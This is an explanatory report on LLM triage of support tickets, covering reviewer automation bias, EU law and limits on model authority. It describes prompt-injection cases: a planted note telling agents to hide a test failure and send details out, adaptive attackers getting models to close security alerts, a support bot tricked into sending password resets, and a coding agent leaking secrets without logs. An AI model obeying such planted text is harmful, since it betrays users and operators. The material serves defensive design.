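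Differences in participants may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks they had no stake or expertise in. In all four studies without the bias, experts did tasks from their own field. Support agents know their company's tickets and deal with the consequences of a wrong label, which should make them less prone to automation bias. But they also confirm a great many labels, and new staff may know too little about the products to catch the model's errors.

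The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a support agent can accept a suggested category with one click but has to search a menu of 40 to change it, the form will raise *a*.

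No published experiment appears to have tested support agents with deliberately wrong triage labels from a language model. The nearest evidence from a working clinic is reassuring but indirect. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases before they saw a specialist. A classifier could hardly tell the physicians' notes from assisted consultations apart from the others. The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's output. The notes could also look alike because the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed, and the comparison doesn't isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong.

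Analysts in security centres sort alerts about possible attacks, which is similar to triaging support tickets. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in such centres, and over-reliance on language models was one of their central concerns. A survey, *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), describes how 45 analysts at one organisation used GPT-4 over ten months. The most common tasks in their 3,090 queries were understanding commands (31 percent), which still leaves the analyst to decide whether the alert is serious, and writing or editing text (22 percent).

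*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a security centre's AI assistant built around this division of work. The assistant collects evidence from several systems and drafts a report, and the analyst decides. The researchers first used it in their own triage work and gave it to experienced analysts once they felt comfortable relying on its output to close tickets. Analysts could choose whether to use it and were briefed to treat its output as support for their judgement. These precautions are sensible, but a user's comfort with a tool is weak evidence that they would catch its mistakes.

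### How closely support agents follow suggestions

The best field evidence comes from a four-week randomised experiment at Alibaba in early 2024. Ni and colleagues studied 5,940 customer service agents, all with less than a year in the job. About half had access to a language model that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution at the start of each chat. These agents could send the suggestion with one click, edit it first, or ignore it.

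Agents used the suggestions in only 21.5 percent of chats. Of the agents with access, 17.9 percent never used the model and 6.2 percent used it in every chat. When agents used a suggestion, they sent it unchanged about three times as often as they edited it. The share they sent unchanged grew steadily during the experiment, while the share they edited stayed about the same.

The study didn't record which suggestions were wrong, so it doesn't show how many wrong ones got through. Access to the model had no significant effect on whether customers came back with the same problem within three days, although chats became slightly shorter and customer ratings rose slightly. Agents therefore didn't pass on enough bad advice to raise the average number of repeat contacts, unless good advice elsewhere offset it.

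The best agents did worse with the model. Their customers gave lower ratings and came back more often. Ni and colleagues doubt that excessive trust explains this, because these agents used the suggestions less than others and were more sceptical of them. When they did use the model, they spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly, which suggests it disrupted their routine. Reviewing suggestions can therefore take up attention even when the reviewer isn't easily misled.

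Alibaba's low rate of use may not carry over to triage forms. Alibaba's agents had to write their own reply if they ignored a suggestion, but on a form where the model has already filled in the category, as in Salesforce's middle setting, an agent who ignores the suggestion accepts it. Alibaba's agents used the model less when they were handling more chats at once. But a busy agent with a prefilled form might save time by leaving every field as it is.

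### When a person and a model do better together

Suppose a support agent working alone mislabels 15 percent of tickets and the model mislabels 20 percent. If the agent reviews the model's labels, accepts 20 percent of the wrong ones and changes 2 percent of the right ones to wrong ones, the pair mislabels 5.6 percent, far less than either alone. This can happen when the agent and the model make different mistakes. The model might correctly label a ticket with an obscure error code that the agent doesn't know, and the agent might know that another team took over invoices last week. If the agent instead accepts 70 percent of the wrong labels, the pair mislabels 15.6 percent, slightly more than the agent would alone.

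A study has to test people, the model and the pair on the same cases to show such a gain. A 2024 trial, summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, did this with 50 physicians. Physicians with ordinary resources had a median score of 74 percent on diagnostic reasoning, and those who also had a language model scored 76 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians with the model would probably have scored higher by copying its answers, so they lost more by not using good advice than by trusting bad advice.

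Other results are more encouraging, but they compare assisted people only with unassisted people. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' work on patient care tasks, and suggests that training in using AI may increase the benefit. At Alibaba, the weakest agents gained the most from the suggestions. Neither finding shows that people assisted by the model do better than the model alone. A support desk can test this by having agents label a few hundred old tickets without help and a few hundred with the model's suggestions, then comparing the accuracy of both sets with that of the model's own labels.

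### Tickets the reviewer never sees

The formula covers only suggestions that somebody reviews. If people check a share *v* of the model's labels, the overall error is

(1 − *v*)·*e* + *v*·[*e*·*a* + (1 − *e*)·*b*].

If a model is wrong on 20 percent of tickets and a reviewer who checked every ticket would cut that to 5.6 percent, checking a random tenth of them lowers the overall error rate only to 18.6 percent.

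At the example desk, the model selects the tenth of tickets that people see first, so they aren't a random sample. A perfect reviewer on the urgent team could send back every ticket flagged by mistake, but the missed urgent ticket would still be in the ordinary queue. Reviewing flagged tickets can therefore reduce false alarms without raising the share of urgent tickets that the model catches.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to stop using an automated aid. About 85 percent of the flags the urgent team receives are false, so its agents have good reason to distrust them. If they wrongly dismiss one in ten of the nine real emergencies they receive each day, the desk will miss an average of 1.9 urgent tickets a day instead of one.

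A ticket sent to the wrong queue is somewhat easier to correct. A billing agent who opens a report of account theft can transfer it to the security team, which could not have corrected the mistake because it never received the ticket. Confirmation works best before the label takes effect, but at a level 2 desk, the first person to read the ticket usually does so afterwards.

### Ways to organise the review

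The review times below are for 1,000 tickets. They use the earlier estimate of one minute to read and judge a ticket, and assume 15 seconds to check a quoted reason.

| Design | Staff time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent judges before seeing the suggestion | 16.7 hours | Reduces over-reliance in experiments |
| The model shows its reasons | 4.2 hours | Mixed, better when the reasons are easy to check |
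| Somebody checks a random 50 tickets | 50 minutes | Measures the error rate but corrects few errors |
| Two people review each ticket | 33.3 hours | Depends on how independent they are |

*Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that people over-rely on a machine's recommendation less when they have to decide before seeing it. But the agent then does all the work that the model was meant to save. The desk could instead ask the agent one question before showing the model's label, such as "Could this customer be losing money or access right now?", and only for labels that trigger a payment or close a ticket. For the refund rule, the agent could look up the payments before the software shows the model's category.

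Explanations take less effort but are less reliable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that they can increase over-reliance, and that they help when checking the model's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also finds that they don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust wrong advice more. A sentence quoted from the ticket is easy to check, but a fluent paragraph about why the ticket seems routine takes longer to check and may only sound convincing. If an attacker has planted a false staff note, the model may cite that note as its reason.

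Random sampling works mainly as an audit (see the section on misrouting) and finds too few mistakes to help most affected customers.

A second reader helps only if the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each accepts 70 percent of wrong suggestions and wrongly changes 2 percent of right ones, and a supervisor correctly settles every disagreement. If the readers' mistakes are independent, both accept 49 percent of wrong suggestions, and the error rate after review falls from 15.6 to 9.8 percent. If both see the same misleading summary and make the same mistakes, it stays at 15.6 percent. The second reader would help more if given the original ticket without the model's label. A second review doubles the cost, so it makes sense only for a small group of tickets, such as requests to change a recovery address.

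Whichever design it chooses, a desk can measure *a* directly. It can attach wrong suggestions to 100 closed tickets, mix these with tickets that have right suggestions, and ask agents to review them all. If the agents accept 70 of the wrong suggestions, the true rate is probably between about 61 and 79 percent. Agents may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the result is likely to understate *a*.

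### When the law treats a score as a decision

European courts faced the same question in a case about credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gives banks scores that estimate how likely people are to make their payments. The banks decide whether to lend, so one could argue that SCHUFA makes no decision itself.

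The EU Court of Justice rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to the law firm Michalsons, it ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The Court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", according to the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2023). It was also concerned that people would otherwise lose protections, including their right to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. The case then returned to the German court to decide whether a national exemption applied.

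The ruling depends on how people use a score, regardless of their formal authority. It sets no percentage, and its test differs from what the review formula measures. With *e* at 20 percent and *b* at 2 percent, a reviewer who accepts 70 percent of wrong suggestions follows the model 92.4 percent of the time. A reviewer who accepts only 20 percent of wrong suggestions still follows it 82.4 percent of the time, because most suggestions are right. Good reviewers may therefore look almost as dependent on the model as poor ones, unless the desk records how they reached their decisions.

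The ruling could apply to ticket labels only by analogy. A few hours' delay with a password problem probably isn't a significant enough effect. A label that almost always leads to the loss of an account or an essential payment would be much closer to SCHUFA's score.

### The AI Act's exemption for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act starts from the purpose of a system. Annex III of the Act lists uses that count as high-risk, and their providers and users will have to meet extra requirements from 2 December 2027, after the amendments of July 2026 postponed the date. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the wording after the amendments, which still has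 four alternative conditions. A system may qualify if its purpose is to:

- "perform a narrow procedural task";
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete;
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- perform "a preparatory task to an assessment" relevant to one of the listed uses.

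A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behaviour. A triage model that uses only the subject of a request may not be profiling, but one that estimates a claimant's reliability from their history probably is. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before launch and register the system. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) simplifies registration but keeps both duties.

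The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) aren't binding, but they show how the Commission reads the exemption. According to the law firm Freshfields, their examples of a narrow procedural task include sorting documents into predefined categories, which is close to what a triage model does. Another law firm, Cuatrecasas, reports that the Commission wants a narrow reading. The exemption doesn't apply if the AI system is part of a larger system whose combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. A model that only chooses a category could lose the exemption if a downstream rule uses that category to refuse a claim.

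Under the Commission's draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). The type of involvement may still help a provider show that the model's task is only procedural or preparatory.

Two of the listed uses could include support tickets. The first is evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits and services, if a public authority or somebody acting for it uses the system (McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight*). The second is evaluating and classifying emergency calls, setting priorities for sending police, firefighters or medical aid, or triaging emergency patients (the Act, quoted in RAYVN's *Emergency Dispatch AI Is High-Risk Under the EU AI Act*).

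| What the model does | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Sends a benefits application to the responsible caseworker | Outside the benefits category, according to the draft guidelines |
| Labels a benefits application "probably not eligible" | Inside the benefits category |
| Ranks emergency messages for an ambulance service | Inside the emergency category |
| Sorts a shop's tickets about logins, invoices and deliveries | Outside both categories |

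The European Commission itself gives the caseworker example for the preparatory exemption, because such a system only recommends who should assess the application. A public office that added a label about the applicant's chances would need to reassess whether the exemption applies. The exemption seems hard to claim for emergency messages, even if a dispatcher confirms every priority label, because the Act lists classifying and prioritising them as high-risk uses in their own right.

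Most commercial support desks do neither kind of work. A software company that sorts login problems and refund requests doesn't need the exemption, because its model isn't on the high-risk list. Labeling an invoice ticket "urgent" doesn't make it an emergency call. The company should check the list again if it starts handling tickets for a benefits office, because the model would then have a different purpose.

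## How to limit a triage model's authority, and what each limit prevents

Reviewers miss some of a triage model's mistakes, so a support desk also has to limit the harm that the mistakes they miss can do. Similarly, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thinks defenders can at best make prompt injection less likely or less harmful, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* (2026).

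Filters make a successful prompt injection less likely. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) reports that a combination of filters, warnings and output checks cut the attack success rate from 73.2 to 8.7 percent, but it tested models from around 2023 and attacks that did not adapt to the defenses. An attacker whose text fails can also send another ticket. Limits on authority make a successful attack less harmful, and several of them work even if the model follows every planted instruction.

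### A fixed list that ordinary code checks

The model's answer is only text until other software acts on it, so ordinary code can check it first. The code compares each field with the desk's list of permitted values. If any value isn't on the list, the code should send the ticket to a person instead of guessing what the model meant. A short list also lets staff test every permitted combination in advance.

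The check keeps links, messages and invented team names out of the label fields. A valid label on the wrong ticket still passes, but code can catch some of these mistakes by looking at company records. For example, it can reject the category "duplicate charge" unless the customer's account shows two equal payments within a few days.

The main drawback is that someone has to keep the list of categories up to date. When the company launches a product, tickets about it have no proper category until somebody adds one. If 3 percent of tickets fit nothing on the list, a person at the example desk has to sort 30 a day, which takes about half an hour.

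### No general tools and no shared credentials

A triage model can choose a label without tools, so it doesn't need the ability to run commands, which made Cline's triage model so dangerous. Ordinary code can supply any customer facts the model needs.

Some triage systems have to run instructions from strangers. Elastic, a search software company, uses AI to triage bug reports from outside researchers, and its system has to try the steps in a report to see whether the bug is real. Each run gets a new virtual machine, which shuts down afterwards and keeps nothing. Elastic says the machine holds no useful credentials and a filter controls its outgoing traffic. The system also rejects about 70 percent of reports before running anything from them.

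These measures prevent an attacker from using the model to steal keys or tamper with other jobs, but they don't prevent wrong labels or misleading summaries. They also take programming time, because somebody has to write code for each lookup that an AI agent could have improvised. A separate account for the model takes some administration, but it lets the desk see in the ticket history which changes the model made.

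### A separate component that posts the results

Some account must have permission to write the label to the ticket. It can belong to a small program outside the model's process, which works like this:

1. Ordinary code takes a new ticket, keeps its number and gives the model only the text.
2. The model returns a category, a priority and a summary.
3. The posting program checks these fields and writes them once, to the ticket whose number the code kept.

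Because the model never supplies the ticket number, text in one ticket can't make the model change another ticket. GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which people use for issue triage among other things, work similarly. By default, the AI agent's job can only read, and a separate job with narrower permissions checks the proposed changes and makes them.

In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) tested a design of this kind with a note in an online order form. Cypress, a program that tests websites, checked whether the page shortened long notes to 40 characters. The check failed, and Cypress printed the entire note in its failure message, as it does with any unexpected text. An AI agent then read the message to write a summary for developers.

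The note contained instructions for any AI assistant to leave this failure out of its summary, send the details to an outside address and call tools the task did not require. However, the AI agent could read the results only through one controlled route and post only once, through a separate notifier. It had no credentials for Cypress, the servers or the team's chat program.

In 55 runs in November 2026, one open model tried to act on the planted note in 156 of 165 triages. Two other open models tried in 12 and 9. The surrounding limits stopped every attempt. Judged by attempted actions, the two models that rarely obeyed the note look fairly safe, at 5 to 7 percent, but they copied it into nearly every summary, where readers would see it. Some of this copying may be legitimate reporting, since a summary of this failure has reason to quote the text that was too long.

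This is one engineer's self-published test, with one note, a small test page and a demonstration system not used in production. The rates are therefore weak evidence about other models or notes. The finding that the limits worked is more likely to hold elsewhere, because no model can use a credential it doesn't have.

### Designs for AI agents that read strangers' text

Several designs for AI agents limit which actions a model can choose after it has read untrusted text. This is easy to do in triage because the useful actions are few and known in advance.

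In the simplest design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions, and code carries out the choice without showing the model the result. A triage model that returns only a category already works this way. Text planted in a ticket can change the choice, but it can't add an action to the list or start a chain in which the model uses each result to choose the next action.

An AI agent can also write its plan before it reads any outside text. An office assistant might plan to open a calendar and email it to one colleague, so that text in the calendar can't add another recipient. A support desk gains little from this, since every ticket needs the same steps and they can be written in ordinary code.

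A support desk can use one model without tools to read the ticket and a second model with tools to act. The second model receives only fixed values or placeholders such as "summary 1", which it can pass on without seeing their contents. This suits a desk that wants an AI agent to look up orders, though the summary can still mislead a human agent who opens it.

The desk can also keep the ticket's text out of the prompt that drafts the reply. The model first reads the ticket to choose a category, and a fresh prompt with only that category and the company's approved passages then produces the draft. Text planted in the ticket might still cause the model to use the wrong passage, but it couldn't put a link in the reply. The draft would lose every detail of the customer's situation, so an ordinary template might work just as well.

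Giving each ticket its own prompt is probably the most useful of these designs for a busy desk, because a passage planted in one ticket can then change only that ticket's labels. Sorting 50 tickets in one prompt avoids repeating the instructions, but the planted passage could change the labels of the other 49. With separate prompts, the desk needs another way to spot duplicates, such as code that compares product names and error numbers.

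Separation fails if the parts share something an attacker can write to. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes this weakness in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. When several stages of a job share a workspace, a later stage trusts what an earlier one left there.

### Fixed rules ahead of the model: the evidence from security alerts

A desk can use fixed rules to send certain tickets straight to people before it queries the model. The best evidence for this is Canale's simulated security monitoring, published in November 2026.

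In the first setup, detection software raised alerts, and a language model could close any that it judged benign with a confidence of at least 0.7. The model removed about 90 percent of the false alarms it received, but it also left 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks (31 to 44 percent) with no alert. Canale then required a confidence of at least 0.9 and barred one model from closing high-risk alerts. These changes restored alerts for 6 of the 17 attacks that this model had left without one, and added 4.6 false alarms a day.

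Canale next built a complete system in which fixed rules came first. Rare and severe signals went directly to analysts, as did any alert that ordinary software gave a risk score of at least 0.9. The model could close the other alerts, but only with high confidence.

Across three simulated worlds, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of these, 102 would reach analysts whatever the model answered. Whether the other 25 reached them depended on the answers of the model, Google's Gemini 4. It filtered out none of those 25 and reduced false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

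Zero out of 25 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. On three new worlds, the model erased four attacks. Canale therefore attributes the perfect result to the first three worlds, not to the system.

The limits on closing alerts stopped the model from erasing four attacks, but better detection before alerts reached the model made a larger difference. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed part of an attack, but each of those attacks had set off at least one other alert.

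Canale also tested whether planted text could make the models close cases. Fixed strings that resembled instructions rarely worked; a smaller Gemini model closed one case and Gemini 4 closed none. An adaptive attacker, which saw each verdict and rewrote its text, did better. Excluding attacks that the models closed even without planted text, it got 22 percent past the smaller model on the first attempt and 56 percent within eight attempts. Against Gemini 4, it succeeded 17 percent of the time on the first attempt, and three more attempts did not raise that rate.

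Telling the model to treat every field as data did not stop the successful texts, because they offered an innocent explanation rather than an order. Against the complete system, the adaptive attacker erased none of the seven attacks it targeted. In two of the seven, Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert, but another alert remained.

### Why a ticket has less protection than an alert

A network attack leaves traces in several systems, so if one alert is closed, another often remains. But a stolen account may lead to only one ticket, and if the model mislabels that ticket, the desk may have no other warning.

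A customer writes nearly all of a support ticket, whereas the simulated attackers could write to only a few fields in the company's logs. An independent risk score therefore has to use facts from the desk's own records, such as a recent change of recovery address. Rules applied to the ticket text can't provide one, because the sender controls that text.

The proportions also differ, so Canale's error rates don't apply to the example desk. In Canale's first setup, 65 of the 114 alerts counted in the results were real detections, while only 1 percent of the desk's tickets are urgent.

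### Which tickets should go to people first

The example company could send a ticket to a person if the customer's password, recovery address or payment details had changed in the past three days. This rule runs before the model and doesn't use the ticket's words, so planted text can't undo it.

Suppose 20 tickets a day meet this condition and four of them are urgent. The model still sorts the other six urgent tickets and catches 90 percent of them, so the desk misses 0.6 urgent tickets a day instead of one. If all 20 go straight to the urgent team, its load rises from 58.5 to about 74 tickets a day, and the average wait rises from 49 minutes to about 3.8 hours by the one-worker formula. If someone instead spends a minute checking each of the 20 and passes on only the four urgent ones, the team's load hardly changes and the check takes 20 minutes a day.

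Fixed rules cover only dangers that somebody anticipated. Canale's complete system detected 88 percent of attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 17 percent of attacks of other types. A desk should therefore add a rule when it finds a missed urgent ticket, but still expect the next missed ticket to be different.

### Permission to raise priority but not lower it

If the software always keeps the higher of two priorities, the model can move a ticket up but never down:

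*P*(final) = max(*P*(start), *P*(model)).

If the model can't lower a ticket's priority below its starting level, an attacker can't bury a ticket that starts at "urgent" by getting the model to output "low".

Something other than the model has to set the starting priority. Our "Can't log in" ticket would probably start at "normal". Without planted text, the model might have raised it to "urgent", so text that makes the model answer "normal" still delays it. The limit works best with a fixed rule that starts a ticket at "urgent" when the account's recovery address has changed. The limit must also cover the choice of queue, or the model could send the ticket to a slower team without changing its priority.

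The priority a customer chooses is a poor starting point. If 60 customers a day mark ordinary tickets as urgent and the model can't lower the priority, the urgent team at the example desk receives about 115 tickets a day but can handle only 80. People then have to lower the priorities by hand.

An attacker can still flood the urgent queue with false reports. A daily cap on urgent flags would protect the team, but the attacker could use up the cap in the morning and leave afternoon emergencies in the ordinary queue. Tickets flagged urgent after the cap is reached should go to a person for a quick look.

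### Limits per sender

A limit of three automatic priority increases per customer per day would force an attacker to use at least seven accounts to add 20 false urgent tickets in one day. It would also slow an attacker who keeps rewriting planted text, since eight attempts from one account would take three days.

Someone with many accounts can get around the limit, and it doesn't stop an injection written well enough to work on the first attempt. The desk should count verified customer accounts instead of email addresses, because a thief could otherwise forge a victim's address and use up their allowance.

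Honest customers can reach the limit too, for example when a large client reports an outage from ten offices. The desk should keep accepting their tickets and suspend only automatic priority increases, so a person reads the fourth ticket before its priority rises.

### No closing or merging

The model can suggest that a ticket is spam or a duplicate, but only a person can close it. The desk also has to remove any rule that closes tickets based on a label or status the model sets.

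If the model marks 100 tickets a day as spam or duplicates and is wrong about two, automatic closing would close about 730 genuine tickets a year. Having an agent confirm all 100 before they are closed would take 25 minutes a day, at 15 seconds each. The agent won't catch every mistake, but the genuine tickets they do catch will stay open and can still be answered.

Merging tickets from different customers may also put both people in the same conversation and show each the other's details. Linking the tickets in a staff-only note gives the desk most of the benefit of merging and is easy to undo.

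GitHub lets companies separate these permissions. Administrators choose which tools an automation gets, so they can let it update labels and assign people without letting it close issues. Since July 2026, GitHub has also offered a preview feature that holds an AI agent's proposed changes in a panel until someone accepts or declines them (GitHub, 2026).

GitHub's preview also lets AI agents rate their own confidence as high, medium or low, and applies the high-confidence changes automatically. This is a weak safeguard for closing tickets. In Canale's tests, small models trained for triage output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so a confidence threshold never blocked any of them.

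### A support bot that could reset passwords

Meta's High Touch Support, an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of Instagram, was at level 4 because it could send password reset links. Attackers used it to take over other people's accounts. Meta told Maine's attorney general in a letter that 20,225 people were affected, according to TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen*.

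The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* reports that the attacks began around 17 April 2026 and that Meta discovered them on 31 May. Meta calls its figure of 20,225 accounts an upper bound because some of the requests may have come from the real owners. That is at most about 460 accounts a day over the 44 days. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* cites a higher New York Times figure of about 34,000 affected accounts, roughly 20,000 of them compromised.

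Accounts of the cause differ. Meta stated in its letter that the AI tool worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code meant it did not check whether the email address in a request belonged to the account. The system then sent reset links to addresses the attackers supplied. According to Khaleej Times' *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), experts who spoke to Reuters said that attackers' messages had led the chatbot to reset passwords, and linked this to prompt injection. One of them, Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift, said the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

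The same limit was missing in both versions. If ordinary code had compared the address with Meta's records before sending a link, neither a bug elsewhere nor a persuasive message to the chatbot would have been enough to get a link sent to an address that wasn't on record. The code has to check this at the moment of the action, regardless of the model's earlier output.

Meta turned off the tool, cancelled the reset links and made affected users set new passwords. This gave users back control of their accounts, but Meta doesn't know what the attackers viewed and couldn't undo it if they had read private messages.

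### Retesting after a model, prompt or rule changes

A new model may resist planted text better but overlook more emergencies. The desk should choose its tests to match the change.

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model or model version | Honest tickets, past urgent tickets, planted text, and an attacker who adapts |
| New prompt or list of labels | The same, including the confidence threshold |
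| New rule, tool or credential | What happens when the model gives the most harmful permitted answer |
| Fix for a known flaw | The original attack, and other ways to the same result |

To test the model against planted text, the desk can take 100 ordinary tickets with known labels and add a passage to a copy of each. The passages should vary in wording and appear in every place the model reads, including quoted emails and attachments. An attack succeeds if the model labels the clean ticket correctly but gives its copy the attacker's label. If no attack succeeds in 100 pairs, the true success rate for attacks of this kind could still be about 3 percent, or about 1 percent if none succeeds in 300 pairs.

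Changing one thing at a time shows what caused a difference. If a support desk replaces the model and rewrites the prompt on the same day, either change could have caused a worse result. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) uses this one-change-at-a-time approach in a study of 14 models.

A model may also answer the same ticket differently each time. Canale found this with Gemini 4 even at the setting meant to make answers repeatable. If a planted passage works one time in five, a single run has an 80 percent chance of missing it, and there is an 11 percent chance that ten runs all miss it.

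Small differences between an old and a new model can be due to chance. Suppose the two disagree on 16 test tickets, with the new model wrong on 12 and the old one wrong on 4. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 8 percent of the time. The desk should test both models on more tickets before drawing a conclusion.

A fixed set of test tickets also becomes easier over time, because staff adjust the prompt until it passes. Each round of testing should therefore include new tickets and kinds of planted text that nobody used while writing the prompt. One tester can act as an adaptive attacker, with perhaps 20 attempts and no more feedback than a customer would get.

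The limits need a test that doesn't depend on the model. In a test system, a short program replaces the model and always returns the worst answer it can. It marks a theft report as spam, adds a link to the summary, names another customer's ticket and tries to close the case. The posting program should refuse whatever the desk has forbidden. Because the test starts from a successful attack, its result stays valid when the company changes models.

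Reading the settings page is not enough to confirm that a limit works. Elad Meged of Novee Security attacked AI coding agents in their vendors' own projects, in setups that the vendors ship or recommend. In Google's Gemini CLI, he found that a restriction the operator had configured did not apply when a command ran, according to Help Net Security.

Meged also reported a series of flaws in Anthropic's Claude Code Action. Each fix closed the specific flaw, but he learned from it where to look next. In the last round, he recovered secrets by a route that didn't connect to an attacker's server and left no logs. A tester who only repeated the original attack, or only watched the logs, would have concluded that the problem was solved.

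Before switching models, the desk can run the new model beside the old one for a day without using the new model's answers. If the two disagree on 5 percent of 1,000 tickets, someone has to read 50 tickets. The desk can find mistakes this way on real tickets that aren't in a test set, but it will miss any emergency that both models rank as ordinary.

### The four levels of authority compared

A desk that can implement only one limit should choose it according to the model's level. The times in the table are rough, except for the audit estimate at the example desk and the 44 days in Meta's case.

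| Level | Worst outcome | Can the desk reverse it? | Time to notice | Limit that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The model suggests | A support agent trusts a false summary and helps a thief | A label, easily; the agent's action, not always | Minutes if the agent reads the ticket, otherwise when the customer complains | Fixed fields, with the customer's own words beside them |
| 2. The model writes fields | A report of theft or an outage waits in the wrong queue | The label, but not the lost hours | Hours or days; the daily audit of 50 tickets needs 19 days on average to find a first miss | Fixed rules that send known dangers to people first |
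| 3. The model closes tickets or replies | A genuine report disappears, or a customer acts on a false answer | The desk can reopen a ticket but can't unsend a reply | When the customer writes again, which may never happen | No permission to close or send without a person |
| 4. The model acts on accounts or money | A stranger takes over an account or receives a payment | Access, usually; exposed messages and spent money, often not | 44 days in Meta's case | A check of identity or payment records in ordinary code at the moment of the action |
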